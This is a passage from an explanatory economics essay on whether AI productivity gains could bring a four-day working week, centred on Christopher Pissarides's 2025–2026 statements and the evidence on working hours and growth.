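where X is what the worker produces, b is the worker's share of it and a is a fixed amount. When AI raises what an hour of work produces, bX grows faster with each hour, which strengthens the substitution effect. A worker who could easily get a good job elsewhere can also insist on a larger a, which they receive however long they work and which therefore has an income effect. A worker without good alternatives gets the incentive to work more without the extra income that would make time off attractive. (The simplest version of the model leaves out this income effect, and Jiang and colleagues add it in an extension.)

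The diaries fit this account. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working hours in occupations at the 75th percentile of AI exposure rose by 3.75 relative to those at the 25th percentile. The increase was larger where a few employers dominated local hiring in an occupation, leaving workers with little bargaining power.

But 3.75 hours is a surprisingly large effect for a chatbot's first year. Jiang and colleagues measured exposure to AI by comparing descriptions of job tasks with the text of AI patents, so they did not know who used AI. Each person also described only one day, so they were comparing different people in different years. Humlum and Vestergaard knew who used chatbots and followed the same workers over time, so their finding of no change in hours deserves more weight. None of these studies found that AI had shortened employees' official working week.

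### Who would have to act

In *Work time reduction*, the economist David Spencer (2026) does not expect technology or employers to shorten the working week by themselves. He argues that AI will leave many jobs in place and create new ones. It could also make marketing more effective, which would increase consumption and the amount of work. If AI does put people out of work, wages may fall until hiring people is cheaper than automating, as it still is for hand car washes.

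Spencer does not expect the four-day trials to spread far either. Most employers would have to pay for extra staff or idle premises, and people on hourly pay could lose a fifth of their income. He points out that workers won shorter hours in the past through strikes and legislation, and he blames weaker unions for much of the lack of progress in recent decades. In Britain the Labour government has resisted trials in the public sector, and governments in Greece and Germany have linked growth to working more.

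Dan Schawbel (2026), in *AI will not give you Fridays off*, reaches a similar conclusion, although he thinks the evidence for the four-day week is strong. In 2018 he surveyed 3,000 employees in eight countries, and 45 per cent believed they could do their job in five hours a day if they were not interrupted. Many of them were working more than 40 hours a week. People probably overestimate their own efficiency, but if these employees were even partly right, they had time to spare before chatbots existed, and employers did not give it back to them. Schawbel expects companies to use the time that AI frees for more output. Lichtenberg heard the same from executives. Michael Manos, chief technology officer at the data company Dun & Bradstreet, told him that AI had cut eight hours of work to two, "but now I can get 20 hours of work".

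Pissarides already accepts the main premise of this argument. He told Arad that companies will adopt AI only if it is profitable, and he expects unregulated AI to widen inequality. Those views are hard to reconcile with his claim in Glasgow that moving to a four-day week would be easy. He has not accepted Spencer's view that unions and the state must push for shorter hours. Spencer also criticises economists who respond to AI by trying to protect jobs and overlook the chance to reduce working time. He names Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, but much of the criticism applies to Pissarides's policy work, which focuses on training, job changes and good work.

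Spencer goes further and argues that a lasting reduction will require an economy beyond capitalism. International comparisons make this doubtful, at least for a reduction as large as a four-day week. Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, reports that workers average 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,500 in France and 1,330 in Germany. All three countries are capitalist, and Baker attributes the difference to shorter weeks and legal rights to paid leave.

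Dean Baker, an American economist, uses these figures to argue that hours can fall instead of jobs. He calculates that if AI raised productivity by a third over a decade, 150 million Americans could produce what they do now by working 1,200 hours a year each. He says a gain that large is far more than almost any economist predicts. The correct figure is 1,350 hours (1,800 ÷ 1⅓), because a gain of a third cuts the hours needed by only a quarter. The mistake doesn't undermine his argument, since 1,350 hours is close to the German average and a cut of a quarter is more than a four-day week requires. He thinks business interests with political influence stand in the way of shorter hours.

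Tabarrok makes the same point by comparing two ways of dividing the same total hours. In one, 60 per cent of people work full time and 40 per cent have no job. In the other, everyone works three days a week. He thinks people see the first as a catastrophe and the second as good news, though the difference is in how society shares the work. Unemployment did not rise to match the long fall in American working hours since 1870, which he cites as evidence that hours can adjust. He proposes that governments declare an "AI dividend" and create more public holidays.

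His two cases have the same hours but different incomes. For everyone to receive five days' pay for three days' work, hourly pay would have to rise by two-thirds. Hours are also hard to transfer between workers. If AI replaces translators but not electricians, the electricians cannot give two days of their week to the translators until the translators have learned the trade. Pissarides has studied this kind of friction for most of his career, and it is a reason to want retraining as well as shorter hours.

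Pissarides agrees with Baker and Tabarrok that people could work less without losing income, but he has less need of their argument because he does not expect AI to cause mass unemployment. In Cyprus, according to Politis, he said that people look for new roles when productivity rises rather than choosing idleness en masse. If he is right, a four-day week is unlikely to be adopted to save jobs, and people would have to want it for its own sake. Baker and Tabarrok also say how governments could turn a productivity gain into time off, through rules on hours and leave or extra holidays. Pissarides has called for governments to regulate AI, but he has not called for them to shorten the working week.

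## A shorter week as a slow trend, and the end of fast growth, December 2025 to 2026

In December 2025 Pissarides described the four-day week as the next stage of a two-century-old trend. That trend depends on productivity growth, but by July 2026 he was saying that fast growth was over.

### Taiwan and Keynes's fifteen hours

On 9 December 2025 Pissarides lectured on AI and work at National Cheng Kung University (NCKU) in Taiwan. According to Red Hot Cyber's *The Future of Work* (2025), he said that people worked seven days a week in the early industrial era and work five now, and that four is the next step. He thought it plausible that the four-day week would gradually become the norm, though he still worked six days a week himself. He expected the trend to spread around the world except in the United States, where many high earners keep busy schedules.

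He also thought that most people would rather work three full days a week than six half-days. The hours are the same, so this is a preference for whole days off. People who can afford shorter hours would therefore probably ask for a four-day week instead of shorter days.

Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity site, attributes part of this to an interview it does not identify. NCKU's own account of the lecture covers how workers move between industries and does not mention a four-day week, so he may have made the remark outside the lecture.

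Pissarides (2026) put numbers on the trend in *AI的应用步伐与工作的未来* ("The pace of AI adoption and the future of work"), an essay for the Chinese business news service Yicai on 17 June. He writes that the typical British worker did about 53 hours a week in the 1900s and does 28 now. He believes the figure will reach 15 within another hundred years. Keynes gave the same figure in a 1930 essay, which Pissarides thinks people often misread as a forecast of mass unemployment. He reads Keynes as saying that people who had enough food, housing and education should spend more of their time on leisure.

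A fall from 28 hours to 15 over a century is about 0.6 per cent a year. At that rate, going from five days to four, a cut of one fifth, would take about 36 years, until the early 2060s. The fall from 53 hours to 28 was slightly slower, at about 0.5 per cent a year. In his forecast, therefore, the historical trend continues and speeds up a little.

His explanation is that leisure is a normal good, which people want more of as their incomes rise, and that its income elasticity is above 1. A 1 per cent rise in income would then make people want over 1 per cent more leisure. Actual leisure can't keep growing faster than income for long. Someone who is awake for 112 hours a week and works 28 has 84 left, and giving up work altogether would add only a third to that. He may have meant the income effect alone, before the substitution effect offsets much of it. Even so, he was more confident about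 leisure than in his model with Ngai, where the two effects cancel out.

### Checking the 28 hours

Official figures for the British working week are higher than Pissarides's 28 hours. The average was 31.8 hours across all workers in September to November 2025, and 36.6 for full-time workers, according to NimbleFins' *Labour Stats*. Trading Economics' *United Kingdom Average Weekly Hours* also gives 31.8 for early 2026. An OECD figure on theglobaleconomy.com's country page *United Kingdom* is closer to his, at 1,524 hours per worker in 2023, or just over 29 a week across all 52 weeks. His 28 may be a yearly average of this kind. If so, the comparison with the 1900s is fair only if the 53 hours also account for holidays and part-time work.

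Part-time work also lowers the average. If ten people each work 40 hours and three of them switch to 20, the average falls to 34, a drop of 15 per cent, while the other seven still work five days. The Resolution Foundation's *The times they arent a changin* (2020) reports that part-time work in Britain is more than five times as common as in 1950. Pissarides says that the fall in average hours came from both part-time work and shorter full-time hours. An average of 15 hours could therefore mean that everyone works two days a week, or that many people work very little while others still work five days.

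The trend has also nearly stopped in Britain. The Resolution Foundation found that in 2014 average hours were longer than a decade earlier for the first time since the middle of the Second World War. Barclays research reported by BNN Bloomberg (2023) put the fall over four decades at 5 per cent, against at least 10 per cent in France, Italy and Spain. At the British rate, a cut of one fifth would take about 175 years. Full-time hours have fallen faster, by 2.5 per cent in the past ten years on NimbleFins' figures, but the same cut would still take almost 90 years at that rate.

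Economists at Barclays linked the small fall in working hours to Britain's weak productivity, because workers whose pay has barely grown cannot easily afford to work less. If they are right, the timing of a four-day week depends on how soon and how much AI raises productivity.

### Why the gains are slow to arrive

In the Yicai essay, Pissarides argues that every major technology since the Industrial Revolution has spread slowly. British factories could have used steam power in the late eighteenth century, but it took until 1850 for more than half of them to do so. Edison was selling light bulbs by 1880, but industry took up electricity on a large scale only after Henry Ford began to electrify his assembly line in 1913. Pissarides used a computer as a student in the 1960s, two decades before computers became common in offices, and they affected national productivity figures even later.

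Pissarides gives several reasons for the delay with AI. One is infrastructure. Electricity needed a grid, and AI needs energy, water to cool data centres and, above all, applications built for particular industries, with local data centres to support them. Another is that redesigning work is expensive. A company that wants its staff to work with AI has to change how tasks pass between people, and the tool it chooses may soon be out of date. Workers face a similar risk when they decide what to study. Regulation adds to the uncertainty, and he points out that the European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act.

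Pissarides calls this lack of knowledge about where AI is heading an information friction, and compares it to the search problem in his work on unemployment. A useful technology can exist for years before firms match it with the right work. In the essay he ranks information as the most important obstacle apart from infrastructure. Three months earlier, in a lecture at Peking University on 20 March, he had ranked skills first, ahead of information and location. He included location because AI companies cluster in a few cities. Peking University's *AI Won't Take Your Job* (2026) reports that by skills he meant using AI well more than building it.

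Pissarides writes that slow adoption gives people time to adjust if AI destroys jobs, but makes them wait longer if it leads to the leisure that Keynes imagined. In his Cyprus lecture in April, he was confident that the wait would end. Politis reported that the absence of a productivity boost did not surprise him, because the large gains from earlier technologies came when businesses reorganised around them, and he expected the same of AI.

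Factories took about 33 years to absorb electricity. If offices take as long to absorb AI, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, the large gains would arrive in the mid-2050s. Those 33 years are close to the 36 in the calculation above. But three or four examples make a weak rule, and the delays varied. Steam took about 50 years and office computers took 20 to 30. Chatbots also run on computers and networks that offices already have, so at least their first uses can spread faster than electricity did. Redesigning work around them may still take decades.

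### "The days of fast productivity growth are over"

That summer Pissarides opened the annual conference of the Royal Economic Society in Newcastle. (Bloomberg dates his lecture to 6 July, but the Royal Economic Society says the conference ran from 29 June to 1 July.) He said that "the days of fast productivity growth are over, whatever we do". In a Bloomberg interview, which appears in The Star's *AI won’t bring back era of rapid growth, says Nobel Prize winner*, he said there was little sign so far of any boost from AI. He expected some benefit, but doubted it would match the computer boom of the 1980s and 1990s. He said up to 40 per cent of British jobs, in fields such as nursing and hospitality, were not exposed to AI and would gain nothing from it.

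In April he had said that the gains were late, and now he said they would also be modest. He argued in Newcastle that the strong growth that optimists predict would require huge gains in the industries most exposed to AI, such as finance. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) illustrates what optimists have in mind with scenarios from the AI company Anthropic, in which GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 per cent a year. If 40 per cent of the economy stands still, the other 60 per cent has to grow by 9 per cent a year to reach the middle figure and by almost 26 per cent to reach the highest. This calculation is rough, because GDP also depends on how many people work and for how long.

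Growth also tends to slow as fast-improving industries come to employ a smaller share of the workforce. Economists call this the cost disease, after the work of William Baumol. Suppose output per hour grows by 3 per cent a year in 60 per cent of the economy and not at all in the rest. Overall productivity then grows by 1.8 per cent a year (0.6 × 3). Suppose also that people want the two kinds of product in fixed proportions, such as a set number of insurance policies for each hospital stay. Insurers then need fewer staff each year to keep pace, and workers move to hospitals. After about 27 years, output per hour in the fast industries is 2.25 times its starting level, and they need only 40 per cent of the workforce. Overall growth has fallen to 1.2 per cent a year, although the fast industries are improving as quickly as before.

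In Taiwan, Pissarides described this movement of workers. NCKU reports that he said manufacturing's share of jobs in Britain and the United States had fallen from about 40 per cent to about 8, and that labour may have to keep moving from high-productivity industries to low-productivity services. The Yicai essay contains a good example, although he uses it to show that people will always invent new jobs. In the park near his London home, professionals now walk the dogs that owners used to walk themselves, and a notice limits them to five at once. The work is pleasant and well paid, but a walker limited to five dogs cannot become much more productive.

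The same essay also gives an example in which AI could speed up growth. AI can now do in minutes the searches that took junior lawyers hours, so law firms hire fewer of them. If young people become engineers instead, he writes, the economy may grow faster, and he cites 1991 research on the allocation of talent. His July forecast therefore depends partly on where displaced workers go. If most go into care and hospitality, growth slows as in the earlier example.

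### How much growth a four-day week needs

The July remarks make a four-day week across the whole economy much harder to reach than one in a single exposed profession. Staff in one profession need to produce 25 per cent more per hour, whatever happens elsewhere, so accountants could get there even if nurses gained nothing. If every exposed job, 60 per cent of the total, made that gain over ten years, the whole economy would grow by an average of only about 1.4 per cent a year. Pissarides's December 2023 claim that people could do five days' work in four "in many professions" therefore doesn't depend on fast national growth.

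If some jobs gain no productivity, a four-day week for everyone requires larger gains in the rest. Suppose 40 of 100 equally productive workers are in jobs that gain nothing, and each worker produces one unit of output. When everyone works a fifth less, the output of those 40 falls to 32 units. To keep the total at 100, the other 60 must produce 68 units in hours that used to yield 48, so their output per hour must rise by about 42 per cent.

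Even then, there would be a fifth less nursing, offset by more of other things. To keep the amount of nursing and similar work unchanged, ten of the 60 would have to move into those jobs. The remaining 50 would have to produce in four days what 60 used to produce in five, which requires a productivity gain of 50 per cent. The table shows how long each of these gains takes if workers use all of it for time off rather than higher pay.

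| Who gets the four-day week | Gain needed in exposed jobs | Years at 0.5% a year | Years at 2% a year | Years at 3% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed jobs only | 25% | 45 | 11 | 8 |
| Everyone, total output unchanged | 42% | 70 | 18 | 12 |
| Everyone, output of each kind unchanged | 50% | 81 | 20 | 14 |

In the last two rows, the exposed workers also pay for the others' day off through taxes or higher prices. Getting them to give up part of their gain may be harder than achieving it.

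The Next Web's *AI won't restore an era of rapid growth* mentions his earlier suggestion of a four-day week and calls his new point "narrower". That description is fair for the exposed professions, but less so for his earlier claim that "we" could "easily" move to a four-day week, if "we" includes the people he now says will gain nothing from AI.

His June forecast could still hold if growth is slow, but "easily" is harder to justify. If hours fall by 0.6 per cent a year, productivity needs to grow by only about 0.6 per cent a year to keep weekly pay the same. If productivity grew by 1.2 per cent a year and pay kept up with it, people could reach a 15-hour week in a century and still earn about three-quarters more per week than now, taking roughly half of the gain as free time. British workers have recently taken much less than that, so his forecast depends on people choosing more free time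 as well as on growth.

### Reasons to expect faster growth

Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has said that AI "may well ride to the rescue" of economic growth, but has warned that its effect will take time to appear in the figures. Pissarides also expects a delay, but disagrees with Bailey about what will follow.

The American figures are consistent with either view. *How quickly will artificial intelligence reshape the US job market?* (2026), from the Bennett School of Public Policy, quotes a Bloomberg Businessweek article saying that US labour productivity has "accelerated noticeably" in recent years. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, is unconvinced. He compares growth of 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s with an annualised 1.8 per cent in the last quarter of 2025. A measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of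 San Francisco, which removes the effect of running people and machines harder, shows growth of 0.2 per cent over the year. A 25 per cent gain takes between 12 and 13 years at 1.8 per cent and more than a century at 0.2 per cent. Although one year's data can't establish a trend, the lower figure is the better guide to time off, because people who produce more by working harder have not gained any time.

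The statistics may also miss part of what AI does. *Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports the view of Michael Spence, another Nobel laureate, that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. This would weaken Pissarides's evidence that there has been little boost so far. It would do less to support a four-day week, because an employer needs revenue to pay for a day off, and benefits that customers receive free bring in none.

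AI has improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, four months after Pissarides spoke in Newcastle, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Pissarides had based his forecast on "what we know now", and stressed that the technology's future was uncertain. The improvement since October 2025 makes gains of 42 or 50 per cent in exposed jobs look more achievable. But the index does not measure how fast companies reorganise, which is where he expects the delay, and it covers only work that people can do remotely, which excludes the work of nurses and hotel staff.

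Even if AI did all the work in exposed jobs, people would still have to do the other 40 per cent of the work. If everyone who now works a 40-hour week shared it equally, each would work 16 hours a week, close to the 15-hour week Keynes imagined. But accountants and programmers would first have to retrain as nurses, cooks and hotel staff.
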